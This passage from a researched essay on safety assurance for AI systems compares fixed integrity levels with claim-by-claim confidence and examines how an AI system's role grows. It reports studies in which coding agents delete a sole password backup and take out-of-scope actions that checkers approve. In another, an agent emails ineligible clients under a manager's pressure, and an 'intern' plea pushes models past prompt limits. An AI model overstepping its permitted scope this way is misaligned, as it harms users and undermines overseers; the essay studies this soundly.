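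Another objection is that general-purpose models are hard to keep to one use, as Weissman and colleagues' experiment with medical advice suggests. This is a good reason not to rely on a prompt instruction to keep the assistant within its role. It is a weaker objection to a guard on orders, which works whether or not the model follows its instructions. But when a person reads the model's advice and acts on it, there is no later step at which a program could intervene. Guards are therefore much better at restricting what an AI system does through other machines than at restricting its influence on people.

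Guards also raise false alarms. Suppose the dose check blocks 20 of the day's 1,000 orders, and only one of the 20 is dangerous. Pharmacists will correctly release the other 19, and after a few weeks they may release all 20 without much thought or ask for a higher limit. Some of those requests will be justified, since a cancer patient may need a dose of morphine that would kill somebody else. So the guard's limits can drift just as the assistant's role can, and every change to the limits should need approval from somebody who does not have to deal with the alarms.

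## Setting confidence claim by claim instead of by level

A guard lets engineers require strong evidence for one small component and much less for the language model behind it. Some safety researchers would go further and set the evidence required for each safety claim by how critical that claim is, so two claims about the same system could need very different amounts.

They argue that a single level is too coarse. If the hospital assistant is assigned a high level because it suggests doses, the hospital must apply strict methods to everything else the assistant does, including laying out letters. Lundteigen's rule that a safety integrity level belongs to one function, never to a whole system, largely avoids this problem. But even one function can depend on many claims, and some matter far more than others.

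Confidence here means how sure someone should be that a claim is true, given the evidence. It is separate from any failure rate stated in the claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare it to a weather forecast. If a forecaster who has been right 19 times in 20 predicts sunshine, we can be 95% confident in the prediction. A hospital could likewise be 60% or 99% sure that its assistant states a dangerous dose in no more than one letter in 10,000. On the same evidence, it could be surer of a weaker claim, such as no more than one letter in 1,000.

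### Why tables of methods do not suit machine learning

Under IEC 61508, engineers work out a function's SIL, then consult tables of suitable methods for each stage of software development. A standards committee could in principle write similar tables for machine learning, with stricter rules on training data at SIL 3 than at SIL 2. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) argue that this would hardly work, for two reasons.

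The new methods ought to be as effective for a trained model as the old ones are for conventional software at the same SIL. But nobody can check this, because the standards don't state how effective the old methods are. Engineers apply the SIL failure probabilities only to random hardware faults, and the standards treat every software fault as systematic.

The other reason is that trained models fail too often. A SIL 4 function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but Adler and Klaes put the error rate of models for common classification tasks at between one in 10 and one in 1,000, even after developers have applied many of the usual precautions. This objection has weakened because models have improved a great deal since 2022, but the objection about effectiveness does not depend on how good the models are.

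Adler and Klaes propose that developers instead argue, in a safety case, that their chosen methods are sufficient for their particular system. The developers would first show that conventional software could not reasonably do the job, then that the design limits the harm a wrong output can do. Finally, they would argue that dangerous errors are rare enough.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how the last step could work for a car that must recognise stop signs on German roads. The developers want to be 99.99% confident in the claim that the car's camera system misses fewer than one stop sign in 500 without warning that it is unsure. They test the system on 100,000 images of stop signs. A system that missed exactly one sign in 500 would miss about 200 of them, but the developers need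 to see fewer than 149 misses to reach the required confidence. If they needed less confidence, they could accept more misses in the same test.

The car may also cross into France, where nobody has tested it. Kläs and colleagues count every use outside the tested conditions as a failure, because nobody can test an unlimited range of other conditions. If one use in 2,000 falls outside the tested conditions, such uses account for a quarter of the permitted failures. If one in 500 does, they account for all of them, and no test result can support the claim.

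This rule would be severe for the hospital. If one letter in 10,000 were of a kind nobody had tested, the hospital could no longer claim that at most one letter in 10,000 contains a dangerous dose. Most untested letters would probably be harmless, so the rule overstates the danger. But it includes role drift in the calculation and gives the hospital a reason to estimate how often staff use the assistant for something new.

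### What an argument for a less critical claim may leave out

DO-178C, the main guidance on software for civil aircraft, sets 71 objectives for level A software, 69 for level B, 62 for level C and 26 for level D. *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (Rushby, 2015) points out that this is puzzling when the reasoning is written as an argument. If the level A argument needs all 71 objectives to reach its conclusion, how can a level D argument reach a similar conclusion with 26?

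Rushby, who calls the practice graduated assurance, considers three ways to weaken an argument for a less critical system:

- **Leave out a claim that the conclusion depends on.** Rushby rejects this, because the conclusion no longer follows.
- **Accept weaker evidence for some claims.** This is legitimate, since the reasoning stays intact and only its support is weaker.
- **Rebuild the argument with fewer steps.** This is also legitimate. At level D, for example, developers no longer write the detailed requirements that sit between the general requirements and the code, so they compare the code with the general requirements directly.

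Suppose the hospital assistant both suggests doses and writes appointment reminders. For both, the hospital must claim that the text concerns the right patient. It might check that claim on 5,000 dose suggestions and only 200 reminders, but it could not drop the claim for reminders just because a mistake there does less harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) follow this principle in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, requiring sound logic for every item, however small the risk, and allowing reductions only in the amount of evidence and rigour.

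To judge how strong a piece of evidence is, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, advise asking how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. In an example with invented figures, Rushby supposes that a correct program would pass its tests 98.5% of the time, but an incorrect one would still pass 33% of the time, partly because the testers may be wrong about what a correct answer looks like. If the team first checks that the specification is clear enough to test against, an incorrect program passes only 13% of the time. A team might accept testing alone for a minor claim but also require the specification check for a critical one.

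### Three claims about a dose

The hospital wants to show that no more than one of the assistant's dose suggestions in a million leads to a patient receiving a dangerous dose. At 1,000 suggestions a day, that is about one patient every three years. To be cautious, the hospital gives no credit to the doctor who approves each suggestion, and bases its argument on three claims:

1. The assistant suggests a dangerous dose no more than once in 1,000 suggestions.
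2. The dose limit in the prescribing software misses no more than one in 10 of those. The ones it misses are normal doses that happen to be dangerous for a particular patient, such as someone with failing kidneys.
3. The pharmacist misses no more than one in 100 of the dangerous doses that get past the limit.

Multiplying the three rates gives one in a million. The claim about the assistant's accuracy is modest. If testers try about 3,000 realistic cases and find no dangerous dose, the hospital can be 95% confident that it is true. At ten minutes a case, a pharmacist could check the answers in 500 hours.

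The hospital cannot leave out the accuracy claim, even with two backup checks. If every suggestion were dangerous, the limit and the pharmacist would together still let through one in 1,000, or one patient a day.

Now suppose the hospital ends the pharmacist's review to save money. The assistant and the dose limit work as before, but a dangerous dose now reaches a patient about every ten days. The dose limit cannot make up the difference, because the doses it misses are correct for other patients. Only the accuracy claim can, so it has to become a hundred times stricter.

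| What the hospital must be able to claim | With the pharmacist | Without the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous doses suggested by the assistant | At most 1 in 1,000 suggestions | At most 1 in 100,000 suggestions |
| Dangerous doses missed by the limit | At most 1 in 10 | At most 1 in 10 |
| Remaining dangerous doses missed by the pharmacist | At most 1 in 100 | No claim |
| Dangerous doses that reach a patient | At most 1 in a million suggestions | At most 1 in a million suggestions |

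To be 95% confident of the stricter claim, the hospital would need about 300,000 test cases without a dangerous dose. Checking them would take one pharmacist nearly thirty years, so keeping the review would be much cheaper.

A mistake about the assistant's accuracy also does more harm than before. Suppose one in 100 of the assistant's suggestions is a dangerous dose, ten times as many as the original claim allows. Without the pharmacist, a dangerous dose reaches a patient every day instead of about every 100 days. The claim's criticality has risen a hundredfold, although the assistant hasn't changed.

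The change would also move the index in the American military matrix from 2 to 1, because only one independent safeguard is left. But the code analysis that index 1 adds would reveal little about the doses the assistant will suggest. The three-claim argument shows that the hospital needs evidence about the doses themselves, and how much evidence it needs.

Neither method detects that the pharmacist's review has ended. Someone has to report the change, or a safety case that uses live data has to flag it, before anyone can work out what the remaining claims must now support.

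### Putting numbers on an argument that a model lacks a capability

Confidence that every claim is true also falls as the number of claims grows. If the hospital is 95% confident in each of its three claims, its confidence that all three are true could be as low as 85%. Barrett and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

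The confidence a developer needs in a safety claim rises with the criticality of the system. For a less critical system, engineers could use a confidence figure to decide when they have done enough. Car and aircraft makers can consult a standard to find out how much assurance is enough, but frontier AI has no such standard, so its developers have to decide for themselves.

Barrett and colleagues started from a published template for an inability argument, which concludes that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a particular harm, in this case by helping with cyberattacks. Nobody can test a model for types of attack that do not exist yet. The template therefore relies partly on the developer noticing a new type of attack after release and reacting in time. Barrett and colleagues examined one small part of their expanded version, the claim that the developer can detect a new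 type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It depends on three further claims:

- Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
- Staff revise the safety case within the next five days.
- The developer takes the model offline within one more day.

Each of these needs evidence and a reason to think the evidence is relevant. For example, a successful shutdown drill counts only if staff would act the same way in a real emergency. The argument has seven components, including the condition that no time is lost between the steps. Barrett and colleagues gave each component a made-up but plausible confidence figure. Multiplying these gave about 20% confidence that the developer would meet the seven-day limit. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gave zero.

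Working backwards, they calculated that a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every component to be 95% confident in the seven-day claim, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They expect this to be very hard, and the seven components are only a fragment of the safety case. Even 95% confidence could easily be too low where the harm might be catastrophic.

Bloomfield and Rushby, whose formulas Barrett and colleagues had used, replied in December 2025 with a new method. They no longer recommend either formula for general use, because both give very low results for long arguments and leave out most of how the claims fit together. Two independent lines of evidence for the same conclusion, for example, should increase confidence. If testing gives 95% confidence and a separate analysis gives 90%, only 0.5% doubt remains. But if engineers are only 90% sure that the two are independent enough and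 together sufficient, overall confidence drops to 89.5%, below the 95% from testing alone.

Confidence in the seven-day claim remains low under the new method. Each step depends on the previous one, and Bloomfield and Rushby find that multiplication is exactly right for such a chain. The low result therefore comes from the argument's structure as well as from the figures.

Barrett and colleagues also describe a problem that no formula can solve. The developer relies on monitoring because it cannot foresee new types of attack, but to judge how much harm a gap in the monitoring could cause, it would have to know something about the attacks the monitoring might miss. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more effort into resilience, so that society can withstand an attack nobody predicted.

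### When low risk depends on limited capability

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own, against their developers' intentions, in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, a research group that evaluates dangerous capabilities in AI, explains in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic also applied this conclusion to future models within a specified scope.

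METR has not always accepted Anthropic's level of confidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. As worded, the conclusion does not cover a more capable model.

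In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from very low to low, though it noted the existing evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Misalignment here means a model acting against its developers' intentions.

If a conclusion of low risk rests mainly on what a model cannot do, its limited capability is the safeguard, as the pharmacist was in the hospital. While the model cannot cause a catastrophe, it matters less whether the claims about its alignment and monitoring are true. As models become more capable, that protection disappears and the conclusion depends much more on those claims, so any doubts about them will matter far more, even if the evidence has not changed. Barrett and colleagues likewise expect developers to need stronger kinds of argument as models improve, first that they can control a capable model and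 later that they can trust it.

An inability claim can also fail because the model's role grows. A model may be unable to do serious damage only because it has no access to the systems it would need. Suppose a company tests a model that can suggest commands but not run them, and later lets it run them on live servers. The model is no more skilful, but the old test no longer shows that it can't do serious damage. Developers should therefore state which tools and permissions the model had during testing, and treat the claim as expired when somebody adds another. They could also set a capability threshold and reassess the whole argument if the model scores above it.

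### Do higher grades mean fewer faults?

The case for levels would be much stronger if software with a higher grade reliably had fewer faults. A well-known comparison comes from the C-130J, a Lockheed military transport aircraft. Engineers analysed its software statically, without running the code, for a certification effort sponsored by the British Ministry of Defence. Amey, an engineer at the software company Praxis, recommended the resulting papers, including a 2003 article by Andy German of the defence research company QinetiQ, as useful evidence on software faults.

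German compared level A and level B systems to judge the value of a demanding test required only at level A. The test requires engineers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Critics of levels often cite the article as finding no clear difference in remaining faults between the two levels.

Dewi Daniels, who worked on the static analysis at Lloyd's Register, rejects such conclusions. In a 2019 discussion among safety engineers, *Thorough Test Suite?*, Daniels explained that the team had to analyse the code before its developers had tested it, so the results could not show how well the full process works. The team also recorded every anomaly, from potentially catastrophic faults to spelling mistakes in documents. The worst program had one anomaly for every two lines of code, but it failed certification and the project bought a replacement elsewhere. Chapman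 (2019), who had also worked on the project, asked in the same discussion whether Daniels meant all the code or only some subsystems, and whether those were the ones German had compared.

Even a flawless comparison of levels A and B would be weak evidence about levels in general, because the two differ by only two objectives out of 71, by Rushby's count. They differ more in independent checks, which level A requires for 33 objectives and level B for 21. Comparing level A with level D would be more informative.

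Adelard, a British safety consultancy, has presented the kinds of problem it finds when it runs static analysis on software that others have already certified to a high level of integrity. Certified code can therefore contain faults, but that doesn't mean software with a lower grade is just as good. Accident records are unlikely to show whether it is. A SIL 2 system in continuous use should fail dangerously no more than once in a million hours, or more than a century, so researchers would need records from a great many systems to tell a good one from a bad one.

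### Why levels are hard to argue down

Levels have practical advantages even if nobody can prove they predict faults. An inspector can check whether a team completed 62 required tasks, and a manager who is behind schedule cannot easily argue that the number should have been 40. Adler and Klaes, who favour safety cases, admit a checklist can be faster and cheaper. They also report that the field lacks objective criteria for accepting a safety case, so two auditors might reach different verdicts. Very few people know both safety engineering and data science well, and most hospitals probably employ none.

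Claim-by-claim judgement also leaves more room for optimism. The people who write a safety case usually want the product to pass, and they can easily decide that a claim matters less than it does, or that their evidence is stronger than it is. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this danger of confirmation bias, which has contributed to scepticism about safety cases in other fields. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) note that safety cases can turn into paperwork that does little for safety, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Safety cases, like levels, have not been conclusively shown to work. Habli and colleagues support safety cases but concede this, and say that organisations adopt them because they seem sensible.

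Calculating confidence numerically does not necessarily prevent overconfidence. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve methods of calculating confidence and found that all of them could give implausible results. When they reduced confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.01% in one method, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that anyone using their approach would reject such an argument as unsound before calculating confidence.

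Bloomfield and Rushby are less persuasive about another example. Suppose a safety case averages two claims, one with 95% confidence and one with 50%, to get 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten smaller ones, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. They call this contrived, since ten small tests should each give less confidence than one large test. That is true, but a supplier that needs approval has an incentive to split claims this way.

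For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who work with safety cases and similar arguments. According to Barrett and colleagues, 13 had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and only one had a positive view.

Outside reviewers are probably the best protection. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people who had no part in writing a safety case look for flaws in it, starting with company staff and then bringing in outsiders. They describe a case in which outside reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch. One participant said they found it partly because they had no strong wish to find the system safe. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports serve the same purpose.

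An organisation can also combine levels and claims. The hospital could treat the evidence required by its grade under the military matrix as a fixed minimum, then examine each claim to decide whether it needs more. An optimistic safety officer might still fail to ask for extra evidence, but could not go below the minimum. The hospital would give up doing less work on minor claims, which is a large part of the method's appeal, but it could regain some of that benefit by letting an outside reviewer approve exceptions.

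## How new prompts and tools enlarge a model's role, and who can see it

An assurance grade fixed in advance works if the system's role doesn't grow. If the role might grow, the system can be graded again, but somebody has to notice the change. The choice between these approaches therefore depends on how often roles grow, how far, and who finds out. Evidence on this is scarce because most researchers test a system only once, so they can show that its role could grow but seldom that it did.

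### Can a prompt hold a model to its role?

A hospital could write into its assistant's standing prompt that it must never tell a doctor what to prescribe. If the model always followed that instruction, the prompt would keep its role fixed. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested a similar instruction on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. Their prompt described the model as a decision-support tool in a doctor's office that the FDA had not authorised as a medical device. For that reason, the prompt allowed the model only to give information that supported a health professional, and not to replace or direct the professional's judgement, for example by naming a specific treatment in an emergency.

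The researchers then asked for advice on preventive care, then for help with an emergency, and then for help again, this time with a plea from someone who was "just an intern". The emergencies were cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. They ran each emergency scenario five times, which gave 25 answers per model for each request. They also repeated the whole test with a longer prompt containing 48 examples from FDA guidance. The table gives the share of final answers that broke the rules by acting like a medical device.

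| Request | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, long prompt | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Emergency, with the intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The prompt kept both models in their role for routine questions but often failed when a patient might die. The plea was meant to trick the models into breaking the rules, but GPT-4 broke them every time even without it.

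Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That judgment seems generous, since their selected examples include Llama-3's advice to give aspirin for a stroke, which can be dangerous before a scan has ruled out bleeding. But a model that withheld all advice during a cardiac arrest might do more harm than one that broke its rules. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a prompt cannot keep a model within a set role than that the larger role was harmful. It also cannot show whether a model's role grows over time, because the researchers started a new session for every scenario.

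Both models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the models of 2026, which may well follow such instructions more closely. The experiment also used a standard for device-like advice from 2022 FDA guidance, which the agency replaced in January 2026. Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, quotes Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who sees a reversal of the earlier guidance in two of the uses it describes. According to KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026), developers must now decide when it is "clinically appropriate" for software to offer a single recommendation, because the FDA declined to define the phrase. Some answers that counted as device-like in the experiment might therefore be acceptable today.

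Designers still rely on prompts to limit what a model does. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* presents a design for hospital bedsides in which a fixed prompt instructs the model never to state a diagnosis but requires it to recommend a concrete action, so even a model that followed the prompt perfectly would influence treatment.

### Agents that do more than anyone asked

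Tools let a model act on its own reading of a request. Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, are the best-studied example. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such agents took unauthorised actions while carrying out harmless requests. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files and an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products they tested deleted the backup.

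The first experiment used 76 scenarios prepared by hand, each with two versions of the request that were identical except that one stated what the user had consented to. Each of three models ran both versions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Removing the statement raised the share of runs with an unauthorised action from 0.0% to 17.1% (13 of 76) with GLM-4.6, a Chinese model. The share rose from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6.

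The size of this effect is uncertain. Qu and colleagues regard the hand-picked scenarios as unusually sensitive to the statement. When they randomly varied five features of the scenarios, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Results from the small set were also unstable, with one combination scoring 21.1% one time and 6.6% another. People who checked a sample of 50 runs agreed with about three quarters of the violations flagged by the automatic scoring.

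The software around the model made a larger difference. Across all 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but only 1.1% inside OpenHands, which asks the user before it continues. An assessor who tested the model only in OpenHands would have underestimated the rate in Claude Code by a factor of 25.

Qu and colleagues ran the agents with automatic permission checks switched off. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested newer models with the checks on, so a second model approved or blocked the agent's actions instead of the user. They gave three agents 128 tasks each, such as restarting services and deleting old files. Claude Code attempted at least one out-of-scope action in 24 tasks, and its checker approved 54% of these actions. OpenAI's Codex did so in 58 tasks, with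 93% of the actions approved, and Alibaba's Qwen Code in 29, with 80% approved.

The agents almost never acted out of scope when the user named the exact thing to change, and did so most often when the user described it loosely. For example, when a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, the agent also deleted a colleague's files. The benchmark allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent that. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned, so a human assistant could easily have made the same mistakes.

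Better models will not necessarily solve this, because the checker lacks information. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted Codex's 84 out-of-scope actions, its usual checker approved 77 and a stronger model from the same company approved 82. But when they added a sentence stating which objects the agent could touch and reran all the tasks, none of the three agents attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

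That result is encouraging, but Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the benchmark's answer key, whereas a real user would have to think of the right limit unaided. Both coding studies looked at agents at a single point in time, so they cannot show a role growing from month to month. But they show that an agent can exceed its intended role on the first day if nobody has written down the limits. A hospital that keeps the assessed baseline only in its safety officer's files could easily add a safeguard by putting the same text in the assistant's prompt.

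### Six messages from a manager

A simulation from September 2026 comes closer to showing a role grow. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) uses a fictional small asset management firm in Hong Kong with 415 contacts in its database. An AI agent had to email a quarterly update to existing clients who counted as professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. In the main comparison, only 14 people qualified. Over a simulated working day, a manager sent six messages complaining that the agent had reached too few people. None of the messages permitted it to relax the conditions.

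When the standing prompt listed the three conditions, the agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. When the prompt said only that the agent helped with client communications and reporting, it did so in 13 of 15, and in one run it wrote to 220 people. The paper's abstract compares the 13 with 2 of 15, a figure from runs in which the manager sent only three messages.

Even with the conditions in its prompt, the agent searched for people outside the permitted group in all 15 runs, although it emailed such people in only four. Someone who reviewed only the sent emails would have seen nothing wrong in the other 11. With a log of searches, a reviewer would have seen the agent looking outside the permitted group before anyone received an unlawful message.

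How the role grew also depended on the firm's data. With one set of records, the agent ignored the condition about professional investors but followed the one about consent. With another set, ignoring the investor condition would have added only 11 people, and the agent ignored the consent condition in all 15 runs. Two firms could therefore buy the same agent, give it the same instructions and see it break different rules. A supplier would struggle to predict this from tests on its own data.

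The evidence comes from one fictional firm and mostly from one model, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Voroshilov asserts that small firms routinely leave an agent's purpose unstated. This seems plausible, but the simulation does not test it.

### Medical scribes that began to give advice

The best field evidence comes from digital scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the doctor's notes. Scribes have spread quickly, and *FOI 26-3154 departmental AI scribe use* (2026), a set of released documents from the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, includes an estimate that 40% of Australia's family doctors were using them by November 2025.

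Australia's regulator of medicines and medical devices, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), published *Digital Scribes* to request information from suppliers. The document describes tools that began with simple transcription and are now gaining the ability to make clinical inferences, recommendations and diagnostic suggestions. newsGP's *TGA weighs in on AI discussions* quotes a TGA report in which developers claimed that their scribes only summarised notes, while users reported that scribes often proposed diagnoses or treatments the clinician had not mentioned.

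The TGA then reviewed the products. In August 2026, Tracey Duffy, a senior TGA official, told a conference that the review had found "scope creep", AI that influenced clinicians' decisions, and a lack of monitoring. *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (The Medical Republic, 2026) reports that Duffy said the agency was moving to enforcement. *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 8 of the 12 scribes evaluated had functions that made them medical devices, and that no supplier had registered its product as one.

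This is the strongest sign outside a laboratory that suppliers let products exceed their declared purpose. The suppliers must have known which features they had released, so their failure to register suggests that noticing a change is not enough when whoever notices it would have to bear the consequences. But the TGA gave priority to widely used products, so the proportion of eight in twelve may not be typical. It also looked at the products as they were during the review, and some may have suggested diagnoses from the day they went on sale. According to Medical Forum's *Is there a need for regulation of AI scribes*, the agency considered public information, developers' materials, complaints and expert views. Such sources can show what a scribe offers, but they give little evidence of how often doctors act on it.

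In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance in July 2026. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) advises manufacturers to check whether device law applies every time they change a product, and includes examples that resemble the hospital assistant:

- A scribe that drafts a discharge letter for a clinician to review is not a medical device.
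- A scribe that also suggests diagnoses or treatments is one, even if it carries a disclaimer.
- A scribe that decides which tests a patient needs and orders them without a clinician is one too.
- A scribe that only summarises conversations becomes a medical device if its maker advertises that it guides treatment.

The TGA gives nearly the same examples but adds the condition that a scribe drafting discharge letters must not decide what is relevant in the patient's record. A language model can hardly turn a long record into a one-page letter without doing so. The same assistant might therefore count as a medical device in Australia but not in the UK.

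The two regulators may also respond differently if doctors start asking a letter-writing assistant about doses. The MHRA says misuse and unintended outputs do not by themselves give a product a new intended purpose. The TGA also considers how a reasonable user would use the product, given its design and presentation, so its approach seems more likely to cover this kind of growth in the assistant's role.

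A scribe's grade can also change while its role stays the same. According to SSLMCs, an organisation that advises English general practices, NHS England required in June 2025 that any scribe that summarised consultations have at least Class I device status, the lowest class. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* found that only nine of 118 scribes marketed to British clinicians in November 2025 explicitly claimed that status. Then, in July 2026, MHRA guidance put pure summarising outside device law. A count of unregistered scribes is a poor measure of role drift because regulators have changed which scribes count as devices.

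*Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter from NHS England to hospital leaders, supports the case for foreseeing a product's future role. In it, health officials expect scribes to progress to creating discharge summaries and ordering medicines or tests, a path close to the hospital assistant's. A hospital that buys a scribe today can therefore ask its supplier for evidence about orders now, or for a promise to provide it later. The officials could not predict when a particular hospital would take that step, or with what safeguards, so they ask hospitals to review every change in function and to secure contractual rights to audit the product, including when the supplier updates the AI model.

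### What doctors ask general chatbots

An AI scribe usually gains a new function when its supplier releases a feature, and people can read about that release. A general chatbot can move into clinical work without a release, because a doctor only has to type a different question.

*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with trainee family doctors in Germany. Some used language models to suggest diagnoses they had not thought of or to check conclusions they had already reached. One trainee said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Under the military matrix, a chatbot used this way has an "influential" role, the lowest category with any bearing on safety.

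Interviews of this kind can show that doctors use chatbots for clinical decisions and how they describe doing so, but not how common the practice is or whether it is growing. Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions* refers to evidence of adoption at a growing rate but gives no figures. A survey could measure growth by asking the same clinicians the same questions every few months. It would need to distinguish using a chatbot to look up a fact from using one to decide what to do for a patient, since only the second gives the chatbot a clinical role.

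### What the supplier, the hospital and the regulator can each see

Part of a system's role is hidden even from the organisation that uses it. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a stack of instructions in which the model's developer sets basic rules, the company that builds a product on the model adds its own, and users may add preferences. All of these can shape an answer, but no party can fully see what the others have written. Most model developers keep their standing prompts confidential and can change them at short notice. A hospital could therefore keep complete records of its own prompt and still not know why its assistant had started to behave differently.

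The table shows who would normally be able to see each kind of change.

| Change | Supplier | Hospital | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital rewrites its prompt | Only if it inspects customers' prompts | Yes, if it keeps old versions | No |
| The hospital connects a tool | Only if the connection runs through its own product | Yes, through its IT department | No |
| The supplier adds a feature | Yes | If the supplier announces it or staff report it | If the supplier advertises it or someone complains |
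| The model developer changes the model or its hidden prompt | If it is the developer, or the developer tells it | Only from an announcement or changed output | Rarely |
| Doctors ask new kinds of question | Possibly, from usage data | Only if someone reads the logs | Only from complaints |
| Another organisation acts on the output | No | Only if that organisation says so | Only if it also oversees that organisation |
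| Doctors stop checking | No | Only if it measures their checking | Usually only after an incident |

The regulator sees the least of these changes, and usually late. The TGA took about a year to review scribes, and its findings may not reach the hospitals that need them. In July 2026, according to newsGP's *Little oversight*, a government spokesperson said the TGA did not comment on its review of individual products. If that policy continues, a hospital may be unable to find out whether its scribe is one of the eight with unregistered device functions.

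The hospital can see the most of how a model's role has grown, but only if it keeps records and reviews them. The TGA asks health professionals to check whether software updates have added functions that might change an AI scribe's intended purpose. This is a lot to ask of a family doctor, who may have only a notice that the app has been updated. The supplier can compare two versions of its own product in minutes.

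Regulators have begun to consider monitoring that would combine these views. According to DHInsights, an FDA paper accepts that methods for testing software with fixed outputs may not suit generative AI. DHInsights suggests the answer may be to treat the software more like a person, by establishing that it is competent and then monitoring whether its outputs stay within a defined clinical role. For that monitoring, someone would have to send data from actual use to the regulator or the developer. Duffy said the TGA could not yet make approval easier because such feedback mechanisms were not in place.

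### A record that would settle the dispute

No published study appears to have followed one organisation's prompts, tools and uses of an AI system for a year. Such a study would be fairly easy to run in a few hospitals:

1. On the day a hospital starts using an assistant, it records the assessed baseline, including the exact prompt and permissions.
2. Assessors who know the product write down every use they expect within a year, and seal the list.
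3. Software keeps a dated copy of each new prompt, permission and model version. It also logs requests, searches, blocked and completed actions, and whether a person altered the output before using it.
4. Each month, reviewers compare a random sample of requests with the baseline, without knowing which month the sample comes from.
5. Whenever they find that the role has grown, the researchers establish who first noticed, and whether that was before or after the new use began.

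If the sealed lists contained most of the new uses, that would support fixing grades in advance. If the new uses surprised the assessors but someone at the hospital usually noticed them before they began, regrading would be better. If people neither foresaw the growth nor noticed it in time, hospitals would have to rely much more on guards and restricted permissions.

The sample would need to be large. If 2% of requests were of a new kind, a random sample of 200 would have a 98% chance of including at least one. If only one request in 1,000 were of a new kind, the chance would fall to 18%, even though doctors in a busy hospital could still be asking about a dose every day. Reviewers should therefore also search the whole log for obvious signs, such as dosing questions put to an assistant meant to write letters. The researchers would also have to ask the recipients what they do with the letters,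 because the hospital's logs can't show this.

The main obstacles are privacy and incentives. The logs would contain patients' details, so each hospital would have to keep its own and publish only counts. Doctors who know that someone is reading their requests may take the unusual ones to a chatbot on their phones, which would make the role look more stable than it is. The researchers could ask about this in anonymous surveys. A supplier may prefer not to know that its product's role has grown beyond what its grade covers, so a health service or regulator would probably have to pay for the study.

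## When users come to rely on a system that has not changed

In the last event of the hospital assistant example, the software does not change. The assistant makes the same mistakes at the same rate as before, but more of them reach patients because doctors and pharmacists have stopped catching them. An engineer who repeated all the original tests would get the same results.

Users' growing reliance on the assistant does not change its class under the EU AI Act, which never took human checks into account. However, any grade that assumed users would check the assistant's work is now too low. The effect is easiest to see in the car industry's scheme, which scores the person separately.

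### The driver as part of the grade

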